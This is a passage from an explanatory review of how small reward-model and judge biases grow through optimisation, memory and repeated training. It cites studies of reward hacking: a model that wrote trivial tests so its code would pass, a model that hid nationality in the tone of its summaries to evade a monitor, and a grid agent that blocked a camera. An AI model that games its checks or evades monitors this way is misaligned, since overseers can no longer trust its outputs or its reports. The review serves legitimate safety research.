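False negatives are harmless in the limit only because that second judge makes no false positives. When a judge makes both kinds of error, rejecting right answers increases the share of wrong ones among those it accepts. In the example with α at 10%, rejecting half of the right answers lowers the ceiling from 81% to 68%. PRISM triples the false-negative rate, so this effect isn't negligible. But if its error rates on steps applied to whole answers, the ceiling would still rise from 37% to 44%.

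Agrawal and colleagues also measured how PRISM affected policies. On mathematics and programming problems, accuracy rose by up to 33% in best-of-N selection and by up to 22% in a search guided by step scores. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against each judge. The model trained with PRISM solved 42.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original judge. It also scored higher on MATH-500, at 15.8% compared with 14.2%, but slightly lower on two harder benchmarks. They don't report the model's scores before training, so the comparison doesn't establish that either judge improved it.

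### Search guided by step scores

In a guided search, the policy continues from whichever proposed step the judge scores highest, so an early step that it wrongly scores highly can introduce an error into all the work that follows.

Even a rare error gets many chances. Suppose that 1% of all candidate steps are wrong but score as right, and that the policy proposes 8 candidates at each of 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 160 candidates is a false positive is

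1 − 0.99^160 = 80%

This is the chance that a false positive appears among the candidates. The search follows it only if it outscores the other candidates at that step. But the 1% figure is optimistic. If two of the eight candidates are wrong and the judge accepts 47% of wrong steps, as the PRISM judge did on PRMBench, the chance that a false positive appears is 72% at each step.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The eight candidates come from the same policy and the same history, so they often share whatever causes the judge's error. If the judge is wrong about either all eight or none, there are only 20 separate chances for an error, and the probability of at least one false positive falls to 18%. If the judge is wrong about an entire task or not at all, the probability falls to 1%.

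The expected number of false positives is 1.6 per task in all three cases, but shared errors concentrate them in fewer tasks, where they do more damage. With independent errors, a task with a false positive usually has correct candidates too, and one of these may outscore it. When all eight candidates are false positives, choosing among them doesn't help, and neither would drawing more candidates of the same kind. A systematic bias concentrates errors in this way. For example, a judge that credits blind retries may make no errors on tasks where the tools work but misjudge every step where a tool fails.

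### Rewarding each step only for its own approval

An agent trained to maximise the sum of its rewards can also learn to take a step that earns little in order to collect more later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to stop this when the later reward comes from a flaw in the scoring. They call this behaviour multi-step reward hacking if exploiting the flaw takes at least two steps.

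MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can look far ahead, but training gives the agent no incentive to prepare an exploit whose reward comes at a later step. For this to work, the overseer must base the approval on a prediction, not on what happened afterwards.

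Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The judge checked whether the tests were correct but not how much they covered. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests, often all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

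In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan based on the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the performance of the ordinarily trained model fell steeply, but that of the model trained with MONA did not.

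Both of these tasks have only two steps. The third setting is longer but has no language model. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original team's released data, the exploitation rate was 91.5% after ordinary training and zero with MONA. The agent trained with MONA did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

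MONA doesn't remove a bias that raises the reward for a single step. If the judge's approval includes 0.02 points for a needless search, a MONA agent still prefers that search to an equally useful action without the bonus. But it would be less inclined to put off finishing. Once the task is ready to submit, the agent compares 0.02 for another search with 1 for finishing, and the reward from any later searches doesn't count.

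The method also makes agents less capable, because they can't learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a blunder to experts. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' exploits.

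Approval is also hard to automate. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then rewarding the summary based on the result. The model being trained went back to encoding nationality. A common way to label steps for process reward models is to complete the task several times from each step and count the successes. These labels also depend on outcomes, so they would bring the problem back.

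Heath trained approval models for the grid task, and the best run showed no exploitation. But the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The lack of exploitation is weak evidence that the approval model is safe, because the agent had learned so little.

### Step bonuses in long tasks with tools

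Developers reward agents for using tools. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) lists several training methods that score tool use at each turn and add a reward for the final result. Two recent experiments measured the effects of rewarding tool use over tens of steps.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, studied agents that operate desktop software for up to 50 steps, either by clicking on what a screenshot shows or by calling text-based tools. Before the extra training, an agent that reasoned before acting called a tool on 23.9% of the tasks where one was available. A bonus for tool calls raised the rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33, and the habit persisted when the bonus was removed and the agent always took its most probable action. Accuracy on new tasks did not improve. Fan and colleagues increased tool calls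 deliberately, but a biased judge would produce the same kind of result by accident, making a behaviour more common without improving the work.

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents for an airline in conversations of up to 40 turns. They gave 1 point for a required action and 0.3 for any tool call that only looked something up. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so the 0.3 points rewarded behaviour unrelated to success. After this training, the larger agent completed 54% of its test tasks, down from 58% before training. When training rewarded only the final result, it completed 68%.

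Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of that 14-point gap to a different learning rate, which leaves about 4 points for the other causes. Training discouraged lookups that the agent needed, rather than giving it a growing incentive to look things up. At each turn, the algorithm takes an attempt's reward, subtracts the average across several attempts at the same task and divides by the standard deviation. It then adds a similar term for the final result. In failed attempts, the penalty for failing outweighed the small credit for a lookup.

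This kind of scaling cancels a bonus that all attempts get equally at a turn. But if one attempt in four gets a bonus of 0.02 and the other three get nothing, that attempt receives a credit of 1.73, the same as it would for a bonus of 1 point. A tiny bias can therefore have as much effect as a large one at turns where the judge would otherwise score the attempts equally.

Neither experiment varied the length of the task while holding the bonus fixed. Cheng and colleagues measured training failures on mathematics problems, and most of the PRISM results also came from mathematics problems. So none of these studies tested the calculation that bias grows in proportion to T on long tasks with tools.

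## How a bias grows when outputs feed later judgements and training

A judge's bias can keep growing after the judge has given its score, because later work may start from the output the judge favoured. For example, a language model may read its last draft and the judge's comments before it writes the next draft. An agent may look up how an earlier agent handled a similar task. A developer may train a new model on an old one's answers.

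### Revising a draft on a judge's feedback

The shortest feedback loop happens within one session. A language model writes a draft, a judge comments on it and scores it, the model revises the draft to follow the comments, and the judge scores the new version. Often the same model both writes and judges, under different instructions. The drafts move towards whatever the judge rewards, even though no weights change.

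In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran this loop on 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge and revised each essay five times. The judge gave every version a mark from 1 to 10, using a rubric for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. A team of 23 paid annotators used the same rubric, with three marking each version and none seeing two versions from the same series of revisions.

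With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave similar marks to the original essays. The judge's marks then rose well above the annotators' and stayed there, while the annotators' marks fell at the last revision. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both saw steady improvement. On the other criteria, the annotators saw either no further gain after the first revision or a decline towards the end.

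Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge misjudge quality in the same way because they are the same model. But they had GPT-3.5 mark each version without the earlier drafts and comments, and those marks stayed close to the annotators'. If the essays had changed to suit a fixed flaw in GPT-3.5's judgement, these marks would have risen too. It seems more likely that the judge became lenient because its context included its own advice and the author's attempts to follow it. In the cases described so far, by contrast, the judge's standard stayed the same while the outputs changed.

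Pan and colleagues also varied how much history the author and the judge saw, giving each either one or three previous rounds. When both roles saw the same number of rounds, the judge's marks diverged from the annotators', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. This is hard to explain, since each role still saw at least as many rounds as when both saw one. With only 23 essays per setting, the study could also have missed a moderate gap.

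GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Its marks were higher than the annotators' in the middle rounds, but the annotators' marks rose again towards the end. Two models are too few to show that size matters, but *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found a similar pattern across six model families. Models that revised their own work were biased towards their own output, and larger models were more resistant. In translation, for example, the revised texts became more fluent but not necessarily better as translations. Feedback from outside the model reduced the bias.

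Some of the drift may come from the instruction to revise, even without a judge. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model's answers grew wordier as it refined them without a judge, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Later versions did better when a judge checked each revision and ended the process once revising no longer helped. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite its own instructions. Each rewrite typically replaced about 30% of the distinct words, even when no failure had been demonstrated. The fiftieth version differed from the one before mainly in its labels and adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", yet GPT-4o described it as a "remarkable evolution". A loop like this needs a stopping rule that doesn't rely on the model's own account of its progress.

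### Biased experiences in an agent's memory

A bad revision spoils one answer if it stays within a session, but it does more damage if the system saves and reuses it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a change to the standing instructions raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Such a change affects every later answer, although a developer can read the saved text and undo it.

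Agents can also reuse earlier work. An agent attempts a task several times, a judge scores the attempts, and the system stores the best one. A later agent retrieves stored attempts at similar tasks to use as examples, and its own work then goes into the memory too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to follow what they retrieve, so mistakes spread to later tasks. In its experiments, adding noise to one agent's initial memory made performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks.

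Deleting a mistaken lesson from the memory may not remove it for good. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the records still contain actions that agents took while following the lesson, and a new summary of those records can produce it again. They instead keep the records, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. With three models and three benchmarks, this gave success rates 5 to 19 points higher than storing the lessons. The method also learns from past results how best to use the records, so the gain isn't due only to discarding the guidance. These experiments concern mistakes in general, but a habit that a judge favours could return in the same way.

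*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a judge's bias spreads through memory. The judge scored each answer for quality, then added points for length in some runs and for phrases that claim authority, such as "studies show", in others. An agent wrote four answers to each open-ended question, and the highest-scoring one went into a memory. A second memory held the answers an unbiased judge chose. Another agent then answered questions using one of the two memories.

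Liu used the Wasserstein distance to compare the scores of the answers written with each memory. This distance is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match the other, so a distance of zero means the biased memory made no difference to the scores.

| Bias | Model | How the memory merged similar records | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | DeepSeek V4-Chat | Without losing information | 13.18 |
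| Length | DeepSeek V4-Chat | With summaries by a language model | 2.03 |
| Length | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Without losing information | 0 |
| Length | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run) | Without losing information | 0 |
| Authority | 15 runs in five configurations | Without losing information | 0 |

The length bias therefore spread in one model, and summarising the records reduced the effect by 84%. An earlier run had given a distance of 11.45 for authority bias, but Liu could not reproduce it. The result for length bias in DeepSeek V4-Chat was consistent over three runs, with a 95% interval from 9.05 to 21.10. The distance also grew with the share of biased records, from 1.2 when a fifth of them were biased to 9.7 when all of them were. Liu found no safe share of biased records, but did not test any share between zero and a fifth.

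The size of the effect is unclear. Liu describes scores between 0 and 1, and the distance between two sets of such scores cannot exceed 1, so the values in the table must be on another scale. We can use them to compare conditions, but not to work out how many words the second agent added.

The zeros are ambiguous as well. Liu suggests that newer models follow the task prompt more closely than the examples they retrieve, but didn't test this. A simpler explanation may be that little bias got into the memory in the first place. Liu reports sampling at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time. If this setting also applied to the four candidate answers, the judge was choosing among nearly identical ones. The length-biased judge's choices averaged 298 words, only 8 more than the unbiased judge's. In some of the authority runs, the candidates scored about the same however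 many of the favoured phrases they contained.

Summarising may also work less well against other biases. A summary shortens a long answer, but it tends to keep phrases such as "studies show" when they are part of a central claim. In Liu's records, summarising raised the number of such phrases per 100 words from 3.2 to 5.1. In a separate test, rewriting the stored records to remove the bias worked well for length, cutting the distance from 6.82 to 0.70.

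Liu measured one pass from one agent to the next, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents keep adding to the memory. The outcome depends on how much of the excess length each agent copies. Suppose the biased judge's choices add 8 words in every round and each agent copies half of the excess in the records it reads. The excess rises from 8 words to 12, 14 and 15, and levels off at 16. If agents copy 90% of it, it levels off at 80 words. It grows without limit only if they copy all of it. If later judges are unbiased, their choices add no more words and the excess gradually disappears, unless agents copy all of it.

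### Training the next model on the last one's outputs

The longest loop runs through training. A developer optimises a policy against a judge, collects its outputs, perhaps keeps only the best, and trains a new model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The new model starts with more of the habits the judge rewarded, and the developer then optimises it against the same judge or a similar one.

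In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a compact version of this loop with a single model. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. It had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

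The answers had changed, unlike in the essay experiment. A copy of the judge saved before training accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced at the start and 89% of those produced after training. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between approval and accuracy didn't grow.

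Over five rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose quickly to about 90% and then levelled off, because by then the judge rejected few wrong answers. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time at the start, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

Zhou largely removed the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. The rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the rate stayed at zero when Zhou used these verdicts for training. Only telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped. The method requires a judge that can solve the task and a single answer to compare, so it wouldn't work for a bias about style.

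A bias about style can also grow slowly over many rounds. Suppose 5% of outputs have a stylistic habit at the start, and each round multiplies the odds of that habit by 1.5.

| Rounds | Share of outputs with the habit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 10 | 75% |

A factor of 1.5 corresponds to a δ/β of only 0.4. Ten such rounds multiply the odds by 58, about as much as one training run with a δ/β of 4. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this build-up if each round measures it from the previous round's model, because it then leaves out the drift from earlier rounds. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would never see a rise of more than about 10 percentage points.

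*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that rounds add up in this way in an idealised case. Users choose one output from a very large number of candidates, with a probability that rises exponentially with the output's score, and the next model reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs perfectly. After t rounds, the result is the same as one optimisation run with β equal to 1/t. The bias grows more slowly when users have fewer candidates. With only two, the same preference multiplies the odds by about 1.2 a round, and the habit grows from 5% to 25% after ten rounds.

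The same study shows that selecting outputs by a score can change something the score doesn't measure. The researchers trained an image generator on photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those a classifier could label with the most confidence. The score didn't directly reward any particular kind of object, but some kinds are easier for the classifier to label. Over the rounds, the shares of the ten kinds became more and more unequal.

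### What stops the growth

The shares stayed roughly equal when Ferbach and colleagues added two real photographs to the training data for every generated image. The average score still rose before levelling off. Real data pulls the model back towards the original distribution in every round.

The same idea can be applied to the 5% habit. Let m be the share of the training data that comes from the last model's selected outputs. The rest is reference data in which the habit appears 5% of the time. If selection multiplies the odds by 1.5, the next model's share of outputs with the habit is

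p_next = (1 − m) · 5% + m · 1.5p / (1 + 0.5p)

where p is the current share. Repeating this many times gives the following long-run shares.

| Training data from the last model | Long-run share with the habit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 67% | 19% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% |

When 1.5 × m is below 1, the reference data reduces a rare habit more in each round than selection increases it. Above 1, the habit can sustain itself, and a small increase in m makes a large difference to how common it becomes.

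Reference data helps only if it is free of the bias. Ferbach and colleagues point out that large image collections from the web already contain generated images, some of which users picked from several candidates. People's tastes may also shift towards what models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which this happens. If all the training data consists of outputs that users selected, an option with a small initial advantage eventually takes over. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same final state wherever it started.

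If a developer finds the bias and removes the bonus, the habit stops growing but doesn't become less common. In the example with a factor of 1.5, the habit reaches 29% after five rounds, and a new model trained on unfiltered outputs would still show it about 29% of the time without the bonus. To reduce it, the developer also has to filter the outputs. While the bonus remains, discarding a third of the examples with the habit in each round cancels the factor of 1.5. Once the bonus is gone, discarding 90% of them would cut the share from 29% to about 4% in one round.

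The growth could also stop by itself if people liked the habit less as it spread. A reader may enjoy a joke the first time and find it annoying the tenth. But a judge that scores each answer separately has no record of how often the joke has appeared in other answers, so the joke's bonus may stay the same.

### Goblins across model generations

OpenAI described a single "little goblin" as harmless or even charming. The problem became clear only across model generations. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, the company checked how often the model used certain words. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and use of "goblin" had risen more, but this didn't seem alarming at the time. The habit had not shown up as a failure in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and neither had the excessive agreeableness of the GPT-4o update it had withdrawn earlier that year.

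References to creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, and an investigation then pointed to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's use of creature words dropped. The personality had produced two thirds of the "goblin" mentions in a small share of the responses, so retiring it would have cut total mentions by about two thirds without any retraining. But GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

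OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention creatures. The policy then mentions creatures more often, developers use some of its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training strengthens the habit.

The company tested parts of this account. The 76.2% from its audit of the Nerdy reward is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how often a goblin won a comparison, or by how much. The company also tracked mentions during training and found that the habit spread to samples without the Nerdy instructions. When it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

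The last step in the loop, from those examples to GPT-5.5's habit, is an inference. OpenAI doesn't say how many such examples there were, what share of the data they made up, or how many came from models trained with the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't report training the same model with and without them, which would test the link directly. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected the new model directly. In that case, the habit could have grown without any reuse of old outputs. The post also gives no absolute rates for the words, so outsiders can't calculate how much the odds rose from one model to the next.

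OpenAI addressed both possible causes by removing the reward that favoured creatures and filtering training data that contained the words. Filtering by word requires knowing which words to look for, and the company found that the habit had spread to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so filtering out every example that mentioned an animal would have removed useful data.

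These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instead added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. This suppresses the words but leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

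OpenAI's post reports no results for a model trained with the cleaned reward and data, so it doesn't show how well the remedy worked. Independent evidence is also scarce. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and user reports up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of such habits in the newest models.

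## How much harm an amplified bias can do

How much true reward is lost to a habit depends on how common the habit becomes and how much worse it makes each output it appears in. A model could mention goblins in every answer and still answer correctly, while an agent that deletes the wrong files in one task out of a hundred does serious damage.

If a judge's bias is small on every possible output, the loss can't be large. Suppose the judge's score is the true reward plus a bonus between 0 and δ. Let A be the optimal policy for the judge's score, and B the optimal policy for the true reward, with the same KL penalty. After subtracting the penalty, A's average score is at least as high as B's. A's average score is at most δ above its true reward, and B's is never below its true reward. So A's true reward, minus the penalty, is at most δ below B's, however strong the optimisation.

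The table applies this to a bonus of 0.2 points for long answers, which make up 5% of outputs before training. The loss is how much the average true reward falls because long answers become more common.

| How much worse a long answer really is | Share of long answers, β = 0.05 | Loss | Share of long answers, β = 0.01 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0 | nearly 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 0.023 | nearly 100% | 0.048 |
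| 0.10 | 28% | 0.023 | nearly 100% | 0.095 |
| 0.15 | 13% | 0.011 | 89% | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |

The largest loss in the table comes from answers that are 0.15 points worse, a gap so small that raters would pick the better answer only 54% of the time.

This limit applies to a single score. If a judge scores every step and adds 0.02 for each search, the limit reaches 1 point after 50 steps, as much as the agent earned for finishing the task in an earlier example. The limit also holds only if the bias stays below δ on every output a policy could produce, including kinds that no audit has covered. Experiments with strong optimisation give reason to doubt that real reward models meet this condition.

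### The rise and fall of true reward

Human labels are too expensive for measuring true reward at many levels of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each. They could score the policies' outputs with the gold model as often as they liked.

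The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method of optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and b measures how much the errors reduce it later. Larger reward models had a smaller b for both methods, so the true reward peaked later and at a higher value.

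Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the best choice is N = 147, and it would take about 24 million draws to cancel the gain. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Training can cover that distance more easily than best-of-N selection can, because each step starts from the policy the last step produced.

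Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support, and its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it can't be right there. If either formula held at every distance from the starting policy, the loss would grow without limit. A bias of fixed size couldn't cause that, so the reward model's errors would have to get larger as the policy moved further away.

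Random noise can't explain the fall either, at least in the simplest case, where the noise is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed. In that case, selecting for a higher score always raises the true reward on average. If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, each extra point of score adds an average of 0.8 points of true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better from data in which that was true, then apply the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds.

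They also found that a KL penalty gave the same kind of protection as stopping early. It stopped the policy at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. When they compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. In this experiment, the more capable policy therefore did not exploit the reward model more.

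The gold model is a substitute for human judgement. It came from the same family of models as the smaller reward models, so they may share biases that this design can't detect. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human raters, although at far fewer levels of optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2024 for DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

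Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score across all values of N.

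They also proved a limit on the gain. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 8.7, where the gain is at most 4.2σ. Ten times as much data would raise that to only 4.7σ.

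In the experiments, the peak did rise very slowly with data. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which curve is right. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger models. The fits were somewhat worse when the labels contained random errors.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts that true reward levels off under further optimisation, whereas in the earlier curves it falls. Their ideal reward model scores each answer at its average true reward given the data. Those scores are right on average for whatever the policy selects, so further optimisation may not help but can't do harm. The fall must therefore come from the ways real reward models differ from this ideal. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels, so their work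 doesn't show whether the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning holds for current models.

### Sudden drops in simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases that would give developers much less warning than a smooth curve. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. For each simulation, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed substitutes, with nine substitutes in all. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

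In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy road. The true reward favoured short journeys, and the substitute reward favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which let the other traffic flow faster but left the passenger stuck. The substitute reward went up, and the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size.

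The true reward fell for five of the nine substitute rewards as the networks grew, and the drop was sudden in four of those five cases. It did not fall for the remaining four substitutes. In the video game, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points as they became more capable.

The type of flaw mattered. Four of the substitutes included all the right goals but gave them the wrong weights, which makes them the closest match to a judge with a slight bias. Only one of those four led to a fall as networks grew, although longer training did harm with another. Four more replaced a goal with a different measure or left one out, and three of these led to a fall. The last substitute, which measured traffic on only part of the road, also led to a fall.

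In most cases the substitute reward was positively correlated with the true reward, even when optimisation did harm. The correlation was negative in the case of the stopped car, so that case is a poor example of a small bias growing large. The networks were also small and trained from scratch, without the broad knowledge of a language model, so we can infer little about current agents from the sizes at which their behaviour changed.

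### Errors that are small only on average

A reward model can pass an audit with a very low average error and still make a few large errors. Suppose one output in 10,000 from the reference policy is 3 points worse than a typical answer, but the reward model scores it 1 point better. The reward model is otherwise perfect, so its average error is 0.0004 points. With β at 0.05, exponential reweighting multiplies the odds of the bad output by nearly 500 million, and the ideal policy produces it almost every time. That policy's answers are on average close to 3 points worse than the reference policy's.

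In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any fixed data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees that the optimised policy comes close to the best one. But for any error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a very bad policy. Similar problems remain when training penalises departures from the reference policy. These worst-case results show that a low test error alone cannot guarantee a good policy. They do not show how often a bad policy results.

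In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives a smaller example that shows both the rise and the fall. A policy has three possible outputs. The good one (acceptability 0.9) and the mediocre one (0.6) each appear 49% of the time, and the bad one (0.4) appears 2% of the time. The judge's score gives 60% of the weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the bad output has a lot of. The good, mediocre and bad outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad output beats the good one by 0.02. The reweighting formula then gives the following averages.

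| β | Share of the bad output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps because it replaces the mediocre output with the good one. The bad output's slightly higher score matters only under much stronger training. Best-of-N selection is more vulnerable to this error because it picks the top-scoring output however small its lead. At N = 19, average quality is already below its starting value.

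Gans concludes that a reward can look informative before training and still mislead the policy under strong optimisation. The example depends on the judge scoring the bad output 0.24 points above its true acceptability, a much larger overestimate than it gives other outputs. The loss in the example also cannot exceed 0.40, because there is no worse output to select. An agent with real tools has more possible outputs, and the worst of them may be much worse.

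In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied the case where the list has no such end. They distinguished light-tailed errors, such as those of a normal distribution, from heavy-tailed ones, where extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. They proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high score while diverging very little from the base model, as measured by KL divergence, and without any gain in true reward.

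Suppose the chance that a reward model's error exceeds t points is 1/t². Errors above a million points then occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by at least 1,000 points. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02, because the divergence is roughly the frequency of these outputs multiplied by the logarithm of the increase in their probability. They have become a billion times more likely, but the logarithm of a billion is only about 21.

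In this example, 99.9% of the outputs are the same as before. The "catastrophe" in the title is therefore a training run that fails to improve the policy, and it would be a disaster only if the rare outputs were also extremely harmful. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in public reward models, and their measurements were consistent with light tails. A judge that can only answer true or false, or give marks from 1 to 10, can't make arbitrarily large errors.

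The oldest of these arguments concerns rewards that omit some of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a world in which people value several things and have limited resources to produce them. An agent rewarded for only some of these things moves resources away from the rest, and the paper states the conditions under which this eventually makes people worse off without limit.

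Suppose an agent divides its time between making a report readable and checking its facts, and the judge can measure only readability. Let x be the share of time spent on readability and y the share spent on checking, with x + y = 1, and let the true reward be log x + log y. With an even split, the true reward is −1.4. It drops to −2.4 when the agent spends 90% of its time on readability and to −4.6 at 99%, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero. If the true reward is √x + √y instead, it falls only from 1.41 to 1, even when the agent checks nothing.

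The unlimited loss therefore comes from an assumption about how much people suffer when something they value runs out. This assumption is plausible for clean water but much less so for varied sentence length. Leaving a quality out of the reward entirely is also a larger flaw than a slight bias, because a judge that gives accuracy a bit too little weight would still give lower scores as accuracy approached zero.

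### Conditions that limit the loss

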